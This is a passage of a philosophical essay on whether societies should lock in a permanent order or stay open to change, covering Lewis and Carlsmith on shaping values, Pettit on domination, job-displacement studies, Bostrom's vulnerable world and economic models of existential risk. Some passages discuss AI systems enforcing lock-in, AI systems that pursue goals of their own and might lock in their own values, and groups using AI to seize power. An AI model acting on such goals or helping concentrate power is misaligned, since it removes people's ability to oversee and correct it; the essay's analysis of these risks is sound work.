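Lay died long before slavery ended, so later generations had to finish what he started. C. S. Lewis worried that later generations might lose the ability to make such changes. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others, including the power of earlier generations over later ones. If one generation learned to shape human nature itself, through eugenics and a perfect science of psychology, it could fix the values of everybody who came afterwards. A small group within that generation, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would make the decisions, and the result would be "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".

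Lewis did not assume that the conditioners would be wicked. Parents and teachers had always shaped children, but they had believed in moral standards that also applied to themselves. The conditioners would be deciding what people should regard as good, so they could not base that decision on an idea of the good. Lewis thought they could only follow whatever impulses they happened to have.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that this argument proves too much in *On the Abolition of Man* (2024). If there is no objective morality, a mother who teaches her son to share is also shaping him to suit her own preferences, and a small child has no settled values for her to consult. Carlsmith does not think this makes her a tyrant. He imagines someone who can create either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and beauty. Creating Bob is quite different from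 breaking into the house of an Alice who already exists and altering her brain. Bob is also as free as anyone else, even if his creator could predict everything he would do, because nobody holds a gun to his head and no device in his brain shocks him when he thinks about paperclips.

Carlsmith seems to be right about Bob, and the example helps show what would be wrong with a permanent order. Every generation inevitably influences the next, but a permanent order would also stop later people from revising what they had received, which is closer to putting the device in Bob's brain. The conditioners might shape people so well that nobody ever wanted to revise anything. They would then not have to force anyone, but if they had made a mistake, nobody would be left who could recognise it.

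Carlsmith points out that even if the whole world settled the future's values by a fair and democratic process, the people affected would far outnumber those taking part. If a billion people at a time live hundred-year lives on Earth for the next billion years, there will be ten million billion of them, more than a million for each person alive today.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a way to make such a decision as inclusive as possible. He suggested that the makers of an extremely powerful AI should have it do what humanity would want if people's wishes were "idealized", as far as those wishes agreed. He thought it would be unfair for the programmers to consult only themselves. In *Being Nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith argues that the reasons for including all of humanity may also be reasons for including any AI systems that matter morally, even if their values are very different from ours.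 The same reasons seem to apply to people who will live in a thousand years. People today can't ask them what they want, but can leave them able to decide for themselves.

### Could a kind order allow variety?

A single order could meet many of these complaints by permitting variety. It might give every community its own land and laws, let people move between them, and step in only to prevent things like slavery and torture. Carlsmith illustrates the attitude this would require by imagining a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to fill their garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste but leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector or a man who watches bad television all day. An order with this attitude would let dissenters publish and communities run their own experiments in living, and it could learn from the results.

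The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) suggests that people could have all this and still be unfree. It argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave with a gentle master may do what she likes all day, but only because he lets her. She has good reason to study his moods, flatter him and avoid subjects that annoy him. But a law can interfere with people without dominating them if they control it and can contest it. By this standard, everyone under the kind order would be dominated, however much it allowed them to do.

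French Protestants learned how insecure this kind of freedom is. The Edict of Nantes, which Henry IV issued in 1598, let them worship in many parts of France, and they also had their own fortified towns. In 1629 the crown took away their troops and fortresses, and from then on their freedom to worship depended on the king's goodwill. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave the country. Perhaps 200,000 escaped anyway, and within weeks of the revocation the ruler of Brandenburg had invited them to settle in his lands. Under a single world order, there would have been no other state to take them in.

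The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected to Pettit that people's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. They argue that a slave loses very little freedom through his master's ability to interfere if the master will almost certainly never do so. This may be true over a single lifetime, but small chances add up over a long future. If an order has a 1 per cent chance in each century of withdrawing its tolerance, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 10,000 years, and it could then prevent anyone from ever regaining that tolerance.

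The reply is partly right. People under a tolerant order could live in many different ways, and would lose much less than people under an order that made everyone live alike. Dividing authority among many small powers can also leave people under a local power that treats them worse, and a single order might free them from it. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black pupils could attend a school that the state's governor wanted to keep white.

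Giving all the authority to voters would not remove the danger either. Berlin recounts that Benjamin Constant, who had lived through the French Revolution, thought the amount of authority mattered more than who held it, and that some amounts were too great for anyone to hold.

The tolerant order would therefore be safest if its powers were narrow and its subjects could replace its officials and take it to court. But an order that people could challenge in these ways would no longer be a single top-down order. It might still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but most of the objections above are much weaker against a democratic singleton.

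*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that aim to help people flourish. It accepts guidance that users have authorised in pursuit of their own goals, and rejects goals that someone else sets for them. Pettit would presumably add that users must be able to withdraw their authorisation.

### Choosing now or waiting

Even people who accept all these losses might want to settle on a permanent order now, if they are fairly sure which one is best and think it dangerous to wait. Suppose there are two orders to choose from. One is worth 100 and the other 20, while ruin is worth nothing, and people are 60 per cent sure which order is the better one. If they choose now, they can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If they stay open and keep learning until they are 90 per cent sure, they can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, provided that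 they survive the wait. If waiting adds a chance r of ruin, it is the better choice when

92 × (1 − r) > 68,

so openness wins unless waiting adds more than about a 26 per cent chance of ruin. Over a century, this is an added risk of about 0.3 per cent a year. Over a thousand years, it is only about 0.03 per cent a year.

The result depends heavily on how bad the wrong order would be. If its value were 90 instead of 20, people should accept a risk of at most 3 per cent in order to wait, because even the wrong choice would turn out well. If its value were minus 100, as bad as the right order is good, they should accept a risk of up to 75 per cent.

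The acceptable risk depends just as much on how much people learn. If they were only 70 per cent sure after waiting, it would fall from 26 per cent to about 11 per cent, and if they learned nothing, no added risk would be worth taking. The calculation also assumes that their confidence is accurate. People who feel 90 per cent sure but are right only 60 per cent of the time have gained nothing by waiting, and a society that silences its critics could easily grow more confident without being right more often.

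The example leaves out the risk that somebody else might seize power during the wait and impose a worse order, which need not involve ruin. It also leaves out how good or bad life is for the people who wait. It assumes that everyone can rank the two orders on one scale, which Berlin would deny, and that an order is worth the same whether people chose it or had to accept it. Finally, it assumes that the eventual choice must be permanent, but a society that had become 90 per cent sure could adopt the better order and still leave later generations free to change it.

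### Could such an order last?

So far nobody has made a political order permanent. Even the most successful dynasty has to deal with heirs who want different things and soldiers who may change sides. The Tokugawa shoguns came closer than most. They ruled Japan for more than 250 years, and from 1635 they forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death. But American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell fifteen years later.

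Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any mental work that people can do, could remove these weaknesses. A founder cannot write down everything he values, and later officials will interpret his constitution in their own ways. But he could leave behind an AI system with his values, or perhaps a digital copy of his own mind, for them to consult. AI officials and soldiers would not grow old, and they would not rebel if their makers had given them the right goals. If their goals began to drift, the institution could compare them with stored originals and reset them. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, as long as nobody outside it was strong enough to overthrow it.

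An example with invented numbers shows how much copying helps. Suppose each digit in a stored record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. The institution keeps 21 copies, compares them every year and corrects each digit by majority vote, so an error survives only if at least 11 copies of the same digit flip in the same year. Even in a record a trillion digits long, this would happen only about once in three thousand trillion years.

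But this works only if the errors are independent. A fault in the program that compares the copies would affect them all, and the institution would preserve any mistake in the original. It might also have trouble with new situations. For example, a founder who valued families might have said nothing about digital minds that can copy themselves. Before his stored mind could give a sensible answer, it would have to learn about the new world, and learning might change what it valued.

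Goldstein and Salib mostly don't challenge these technical arguments. They object that lock-in requires a "dominant institution" with "uncontested military and economic dominance", and that no such institution has ever existed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to create one. Goldstein and Salib doubt this, because liberal democracies use elections, individual rights and the separation of powers to prevent this sort of permanent takeover. They also say that rivals who want a binding agreement can already use contracts and legislation, and that a leader who relied on AI systems to control the population might find that those systems had goals of their own.

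The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since one is about what a dominant institution could do and the other is about whether there will be one. Goldstein and Salib are right that the second question is more important. But the fact that no institution has dominated the whole world is weak evidence that none will. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and capable AI could end that dependence. The Tokugawa did dominate Japan, but their rule ended partly because of outside forces, which a world order would not face.

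Goldstein and Salib's own defence of democracy also suggests why rival powers might want a permanent agreement. They use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich offer to share their wealth when they fear a revolution. The poor do not believe them, because the rich can break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because the vote is hard to take back. An agreement enforced by AI systems could be even harder to undo, so powers that distrust one another might want one. They could use it to protect many ways of life instead of one, but later generations would find it just as hard to correct.

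Disloyal AI systems would be an obstacle to lock-in only if people do not learn to give AI systems reliable goals. If people do learn this, rulers will be able to trust their AI soldiers. Otherwise, human rulers may fail to lock in their values, but the AI systems might lock in their own.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that locked-in values would do as much harm as other writers fear, because markets can serve people well even when people are selfish. Carlsmith's thought experiment about paperclip lovers is a hard case for this view. Through hard work and honest trade, they come to control most of the resources in the reachable universe and turn them into paperclips, while everybody else keeps a very large backyard. Nobody breaks any rules, but Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. Goldstein and Salib concede that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consists in goods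 such as art and friendship, and not just in satisfying preferences.

If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right about the technology, it would also weaken one objection to a tolerant order, which is that its subjects' freedom depends on the ruler's mood. AI systems that could uphold a promise of tolerance for a million years would give those subjects far more security than any French king did. But their freedom would still depend on what the founders had thought worth tolerating. A promise made in 1700 might well have protected communities that owned slaves.

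## What do people lose when society keeps changing?

People can lose a way of life without anyone deciding that they should. When a furniture factory closes because customers prefer cheaper imports, the people who worked there may lose both their income and the company of coworkers they had known for twenty years. Defenders of stability argue that such losses are a normal result of leaving everyone free to try things, and that they often fall on people who never chose the change and will not live to see the benefits.

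### Keeping what is already good

*On Being Conservative*, a 1956 lecture by the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, describes conservatism as a disposition to enjoy what one has instead of looking for something else. Oakeshott's conservative values the present because it is familiar, and his attitude to it is "Stay with me because I am attached to you." This differs from the longing for a lost past that Postrel found in reactionaries. Oakeshott thought the conservative disposition suited some relationships better than others. A person may sensibly keep changing butchers until he finds one whose meat he likes, but someone who treats his friends this way misunderstands friendship.

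Oakeshott argued that the loss from a change is certain and the gain only possible, so whoever proposes the change should have to show that it is worth making. He thought this caution suited people who have something to lose, and he expected it to be weak where life offers little to enjoy. The hungry farmers of Xiaogang had no reason to share it. Oakeshott also thought someone could be conservative about government and radical about almost everything else. Postrel could agree, since her framework rules also change slowly. Oakeshott gives people good reasons to be cautious with their own lives, but few reasons to stop their neighbours from experimenting.

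G. A. Cohen went further in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias towards keeping existing valuable things over replacing them with better ones. He had used the same pencil eraser for 46 years and would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for an exact copy, because of its history with him. People can also value something as the particular thing it is. Someone who loves an old painting would not let an artist scrape it off to paint a slightly better one on the same canvas, even if she had never owned it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book containing the essay, notes that a large enough improvement can still outweigh Cohen's bias and justify a replacement.

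Critics have tried to explain such cases without Cohen's principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that an object's history may be part of its value, so a replacement that seems better may not be. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of no great value, and that breaking the attachment hurts them. If Quigley is right, the reason to keep something fades when the people attached to it die, and their grandchildren will grow attached to other things. Quigley's view could therefore support slow change, while Cohen's could support keeping a fine old building that nobody alive is attached to.

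Suppose a town replaces its market hall. Each person gains 2 units a year from the new hall, but everyone who was attached to the old one loses 10 units, once. An attached person with forty years to live gains 70 units overall, while one with three years left loses 4. Over a thousand years the 10 units hardly matter, so they are easy to overlook when thinking about the long-run future. The calculation also omits the value of attachment itself. If the town replaced its hall every few years, nobody would have time to become attached to one, so nobody would grieve when it was replaced, but people would also lose the good of being attached to a place.

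### How fast can people adjust?

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the speed of a change can matter as much as its direction. One of his examples was enclosure. From the late fifteenth century, English landlords fenced off open fields and commons, often to graze sheep. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool trade eventually employed some of the people who had lost their plots. But those people lost their homes and their share of the common immediately. Whether this ruined them depended on how quickly they could find other work relative to the pace of enclosure.

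Tudor and early Stuart governments tried for a century and a half to hold back enclosure. Later historians called their laws futile because the landlords won in the end. Polanyi replied that even a delay was worth having, since it gave people time to adjust. But his evidence that the laws caused a delay is thin. He reports that landlords put their own servants on juries and sometimes escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field, and he concedes that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed them. His principle is still better than this example suggests, because a weaver who knows that machines will take over weaving in twenty years can finish her own career and have her children learn another trade.

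Polanyi also thought that people would not put up with unlimited change. Dale, in *Social democracy, embeddedness, and decommodification*, explains Polanyi's idea of a "double movement", in which markets gain more control over people's livelihoods and people respond by seeking protection. They may get it from a factory law or a pension, but Polanyi, writing during the Second World War, thought the failure of market society had also led to fascism. So anyone who wants an open society to last for centuries has a practical reason to look after the people who lose out from it.

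The sociologist Hartmut Rosa doubts that modern societies can slow down even if people want them to. Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017), in *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, compare capitalism to a bicycle, which stays upright only while it moves. If companies stop expanding and innovating, they close and lay off their workers. The state then collects less tax and spends more, which can lead to a political crisis. Societies therefore have to keep growing and innovating just to keep what they have. Steady growth also requires larger additions each year, since an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about seven times as large after a century.

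Rosa and colleagues say that refusing all growth and innovation would be "sheer madness" while so many people are poor. They want a society that can innovate when people need it to, but can remain stable without innovating when they don't. They also blame acceleration for burnout and depression, a worry the writer Alvin Toffler had raised in 1970. But the figures they cite show at most that these conditions are spreading, not why.

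Japan's example suggests that they overstate the compulsion. Its economy has grown very slowly since the early 1990s, but it is still a stable democracy with low unemployment. However, its government has run up debts of more than twice the country's annual output. Their complaint is still serious for dynamists. If people are free to change but not to stay as they are, they lack half of the freedom that dynamism is supposed to give them.

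### Who bears the cost?

Economists have measured one part of the cost, the drop in earnings among people who lose long-held jobs. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) followed a 5 per cent sample of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986. It focused on people who had worked for one firm for at least six years and left in the 1980s, while or after the firm shrank by more than 30 per cent from its peak, and compared them with workers who had kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall behind about three years before they left. Six years after leaving, they still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25 per cent, with little recovery since the third year. Factory workers who found another job in manufacturing lost about 20 per cent, while those who left manufacturing lost 38 per cent.

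Western Pennsylvania was in a deep slump at the time, but Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a job market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the average loss by only 30 per cent. They left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so the true average loss may be larger. But firms lay people off for many reasons, and innovation causes only part of this loss.

Losses from displacement vary widely around the average. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, studied workers from West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years was only about three months' pay, and roughly a quarter of the workers gained. A minority whose earnings collapsed accounted for much of the average loss. Even people who had held the same job at the same firm fared very differently, and Hanushek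 and colleagues attribute much of this to luck and to personal differences that nobody could observe beforehand.

Some people face more risk than others. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, found that job loss affected the earnings of similar workers in Sweden very differently, but the largest losses fell on people who were already vulnerable. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of Americans who had lost their jobs to new technology, in which young, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much as the others over the following ten years.

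A place can recover even when its people do not. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied American commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, from 2000 to 2019. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of America's own troubles, they used the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict which zones would face more competition. By 2019, a zone with one standard deviation more exposure had lost roughly an extra one in seven of its manufacturing jobs. Growth in other jobs offset only about 60 per cent of the loss in the first ten years. Hospitals, schools and shops then hired enough people that by 2019 these zones had gained more jobs than they had lost.

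But young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled most of the new jobs, which tended to pay less. The original factory workers mostly stayed where they were, and competition from China made them less likely to take a job elsewhere. Nineteen years after the study began, the share of working-age adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower in more exposed zones than in less exposed ones. Autor and colleagues compare places with one another, so their figures leave out what all Americans gained from cheaper goods. Even so, new jobs that go to other people are little comfort to workers who were laid off.

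### Stable communities and safety nets

Dynamists can reply that people who want stability do not need a whole society to stop changing, only a community within it. The Amish have lived this way in North America for about three centuries. Each congregation of a few dozen families agrees on its own rules, and most forbid their members to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid. They consider how a new device would affect the community before deciding whether to allow it. Most of their children choose to join the church as adults, and their numbers have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to more than 400,000.

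The Amish needed help from the law to do this. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Having less schooling also makes it harder for those children to leave the community. The outside economy still affects the Amish. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, farmland has become so expensive that most Amish households no longer live by farming.

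For people who do not want to live apart, insurance can make change easier to bear. It suits losses that are catastrophic for a few people and hard to predict, like those in West Germany. Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, but the unemployed receive generous benefits and help with retraining. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) compared seven European countries, using the same method for each, in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*. According to VATT, the Finnish research institute where one of them works, workers in northern Europe still earned about 10 per cent less five years after losing a job, and the loss in southern Europe was roughly three times as large. About 5 per cent of the Danes and Swedes had not found work by then, compared with 20 per cent of the Spaniards, Portuguese and Italians.

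VATT gives much of the credit to policies that help people back into work. This is plausible, but the seven countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove it. Insurance also cannot replace everything people lose. For example, a Danish shipbuilder who retrains as a nurse may earn nearly as much as before but still miss building ships.

Stopping a change also hurts people, though they are harder to see. China's export boom grew out of reforms that the farmers of Xiaogang helped start, and it gave factory work to millions of people who were far poorer than the Americans who lost factory jobs. If the United States had shut out Chinese goods, many of those Chinese workers would have stayed poor. Protecting existing jobs mostly helps the people who have them, just as Oakeshott's conservative disposition suits people who already have something to enjoy.

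### When one group's invention ends another's way of life

All these replies fail when one group's invention destroys something that another group needs. Around 1871, tanners found a way to turn buffalo hides into strong leather for the belts that drove factory machines. Commercial hunters then killed millions of buffalo on the American plains and nearly wiped them out within about fifteen years. The government was taking the Plains peoples' land at the same time, but losing the herds alone would have ended their way of life. When Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow, told his life story in old age, he stopped at the point when the buffalo went away and said, "After this nothing happened."

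The Crow could not have kept their way of life by making strict rules for themselves, as the Amish do, because no rule would have brought back the buffalo. Payments might have fed them but would not have let them keep living as hunters. English commoners were in the same position once landlords had fenced the commons.

It is harder to say what people are owed when nobody has taken anything from them. Suppose forty people in a village hold a dance every Saturday, until thirty of them buy televisions and stay at home. The other ten can no longer have the dance they loved. Similarly, a boy without a smartphone may be left out once his friends arrange everything by phone. But to keep the dance going, somebody would have to make the thirty come. The Crow could reasonably ask the hunters to leave the herds alone, but the ten dancers have no such claim over how their neighbours spend their Saturdays.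 Mill similarly thought that people who lose in fair competition have no right to be protected from the loss. This applies to the furniture workers too, though it does not excuse anybody from helping them.

### What dynamists should concede

If people may not destroy what others live on without their consent, some changes need permission after all. Dynamists can keep this exception narrow by giving the veto to those who already depend on a particular pasture, herd or river, instead of to an authority over change in general. The group could also sell its veto and let the change go ahead on terms it accepted. But thousands of people may depend on a river that a city wants to dam, and if each of them had a veto, any one of them could block the dam. A court or legislature would sometimes have to overrule them, and it should then try to give them other land instead of money, since money would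 not let them live as they had before.

Dynamists should also accept that voters may slow some changes down, provided the delay has an end date. Without one, the people it protects will keep asking for more time, and the delay becomes a ban. Even a fixed date does not guarantee that people will use the time to prepare. In 1995 governments agreed to phase out quotas on imported textiles and clothing over ten years, but rich countries kept most of the important ones until the last day. Imports from China then jumped in 2005, and many workers were little better prepared than in 1995.

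Insurance should be the easiest concession for dynamists to make, because they ask some people to bear the losses from experiments that mostly benefit others. It would also address part of Rosa's complaint, since people with an income to fall back on can more easily refuse a change.

Insurance alone doesn't answer Cohen's argument, because it can't bring back an old town or a dead language. Keeping the town leaves the next generation free to keep or demolish it, while demolishing it removes that choice for good. Dynamists want later people to be able to correct earlier mistakes, so they have their own reason to preserve some things they could improve on.

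## Can a society that is free to experiment survive dangerous inventions?

People can correct their mistakes only if they survive them. In the earlier example of a society trying new ways of life, a trial was not worthwhile if it had more than a 6 per cent chance of leaving later generations with nothing. A society that lets anyone invent things cannot rule out an invention that dangerous, and a long future gives people many chances to make one.

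### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball only through luck, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

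Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But suppose it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If a government had closed its physics departments, thousands of students would have wondered why. Once the secret was out, nobody could have confiscated all the glass, and some people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

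Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means an event that kills at least 15 per cent of humanity or halves the world's output for more than ten years, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

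He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| **Type 2a** | A few powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | Weapons that make it safe to strike first and dangerous to wait |
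| **Type 2b** | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing a little harm, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| **Type 0** | Well-meaning people go ahead with something that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Excellent scientists have missed hidden dangers before. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Years earlier, other physicists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

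### Watching everybody

Bostrom thinks that halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. He also doubts that making people kinder would do much about weapons that anyone can make. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to ruin civilisation. If the number needed is between one and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, then cutting the number of willing people from 10,000 to 5,000 would save civilisation only about 7.5 per cent of the time.

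Bostrom therefore turns to policing. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, about 8,000 people would, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the recordings and alert an officer if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

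Governments could still attack one another or refuse to cut their emissions, so he thinks a world with those vulnerabilities would also need a global authority that could force them to cooperate. Parts of this system might have to exist before the dangerous invention does. If a scientific journal published a result one week and a blogger explained the next week how to kill millions with it, there would be no time to build a surveillance system.

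Bostrom does not recommend building this surveillance system, and he warns that it could help a despot crush a rebellion. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal something better. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the recordings, and his argument also supports policing only acts that nearly everybody abhors. But a system that can spot every bomb-maker can also spot people who break other rules, such as the eighteen farmers of Xiaogang, who could not have made their secret agreement while wearing freedom tags.

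### How much risk can a long future bear?

Small risks from many inventions can add up to a large one over time. Suppose freedom to experiment adds a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year. Hardly anybody would notice this in a lifetime, but the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 1,000 years is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 years, it is about one in 22,000. At that level of risk, even the earlier case for waiting a thousand years before choosing a permanent order would fail.

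People could survive indefinitely if the risk of catastrophe kept falling. If it were 0.1 per cent a year for the first century and halved in every century after that, all future yearly risks would add up to about 0.2, and the chance of never having a catastrophe would be e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 82 per cent. If the risk stops falling at any level above zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen. So an open society can survive without being perfectly safe now, but only if its people keep making it safer.

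### Toner's three replies

Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until 2023, calls Bostrom's paper her least favourite on existential risk. She thinks worldwide surveillance is about as stasist as a policy can be. She sees the same tendency in several AI safety proposals, though she doesn't think AI safety is stasist in itself. Many people in the field assumed that fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be better because a few projects could coordinate more easily and governments could oversee them. Some want to prevent misuse by keeping powerful systems in few hands. In 2023 some also wanted to require developers to get a licence before training the most advanced models. Toner also criticises asking people for their "theory of victory", because it encourages them to fix on one final outcome.

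People often ask her what else could be done about black balls. She first answers that if they exist, humanity is probably doomed. This does little to refute Bostrom, who argues that a world with black balls could survive if it prepared.

Her second answer is better. People who focus on black balls tend to ignore how bad their solutions would be in a world without any. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the urn contains a black ball, and surveillance would save civilisation from it half the time. Surveillance then prevents a disaster in 5 per cent of cases. If it has more than a 5 per cent chance of creating an equally bad permanent tyranny, people are better off without it. Nobody knows the real figures, but Bostrom agrees that the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true.

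Toner's third answer is that many dangerous inventions are probably dark grey, and how much harm they do depends on the society that has them. Bostrom's account of the Cold War supports this. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the stand-off became more stable in the 1960s, once both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. The bombs were no less destructive, but each side had less reason to use them first.

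Toner is equally critical of people who reject these solutions and then forget the problem. Nobody can experiment if humanity is extinct, or if AI systems have taken control. People could also lose their influence gradually, by leaving more and more decisions to machines, or suddenly, if a small group used AI to seize power. She concludes that preventing an AI disaster by "massively concentrating power" would not count as success, since it would end dynamism too.

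She admits she has no full solution, but favours making AI companies disclose more, protecting whistleblowers and paying for outside audits. She also wants most AI models to be open, with extra precautions before developers release the most advanced ones. These measures help people criticise and correct what companies do, as Postrel's rules require. They work best against dangers that someone can notice in time, and would do little to stop a person making something dangerous at home with glass and a battery.

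### When should people stop?

Economists have tried to work out how much danger is worth accepting for growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. The only choice is how many years to use it. In a talk for Markus Academy (2023), Princeton's online lecture series, Jones said that AI differs from nuclear weapons because its potential benefits are as extraordinary as its dangers.

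Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as 10 per cent more income is worth more than a 1 per cent risk to everyone's life. That is true until people value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year. Jones starts from a value of about six times. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, however rich they already are, the value rises to 6 + ln *m* once incomes are *m* times as high. People should therefore stop when

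6 + ln *m* = 10,

at which point incomes are about 55 times as high. This takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction.

If each doubling of income instead adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, people should stop after four and a half years, when incomes are 57 per cent higher and the total risk is about 4 per cent. The answer depends heavily on how much people who are already rich benefit from more money. People would also accept more risk if AI cured diseases as well as raising incomes, because they could then gain years of life as well as lose them.

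Jones's model is static, so it doesn't follow what happens to later generations. It also assumes that the danger ends as soon as people stop using the AI.

### Could faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop the assumption that it is safe to stop inventing. People already have nuclear weapons and can already engineer pathogens. If they invented nothing more, they would face the same danger every year until it destroyed them. But if better vaccines and treaties will make them safer, faster progress will make them safer sooner. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a dangerous stage that lasts a century carries a total risk of about 10 per cent, and getting past it in half the time cuts that to about 5 per cent.

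This works only if later technology is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that people will make it safer. As people get richer, they gain less from each further purchase and have more to lose by dying, so a richer society should give up more for safety. The risk would then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

In their simulation, the yearly risk is proportional to

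*C*<sup>2</sup> / *A*,

where *A* is the most that society could consume and *C* is what it actually consumes. If people consume everything they can, the risk rises as they get richer. If they keep consuming the same amount while *A* doubles, and put the rest into safety, the risk halves. In the long run *A* grows by 2 per cent a year, people let their consumption grow by only 0.8 per cent, and the risk falls by about 0.4 per cent of itself each year. That is fast enough for humanity to have a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, starting from a risk of 0.1 per cent a year today. Jumping ahead by ten years raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

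As in Jones's model, much depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income always added as much wellbeing as the last, people would never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe would be certain.

The argument is also weaker when the danger comes from inventing things rather than from having them. Drawing from Bostrom's urn twice as fast does not change which balls are in it. If each draw carries the same risk no matter when it happens, speed does not change the total risk, and only stopping reduces it. Moving faster can increase the total risk if drawing several balls at once is more dangerous than drawing them one at a time, perhaps because people cannot learn from the first before they draw the second. In their model, a good policy response makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In the summary of their later version,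 Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) nevertheless conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high.

### Who will pay for safety?

The most doubtful assumption is that governments will respond well. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), similarly warn that the risk may never start to fall if people cannot coordinate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say their argument is not a case against regulation, since growth in their model makes people safer mainly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

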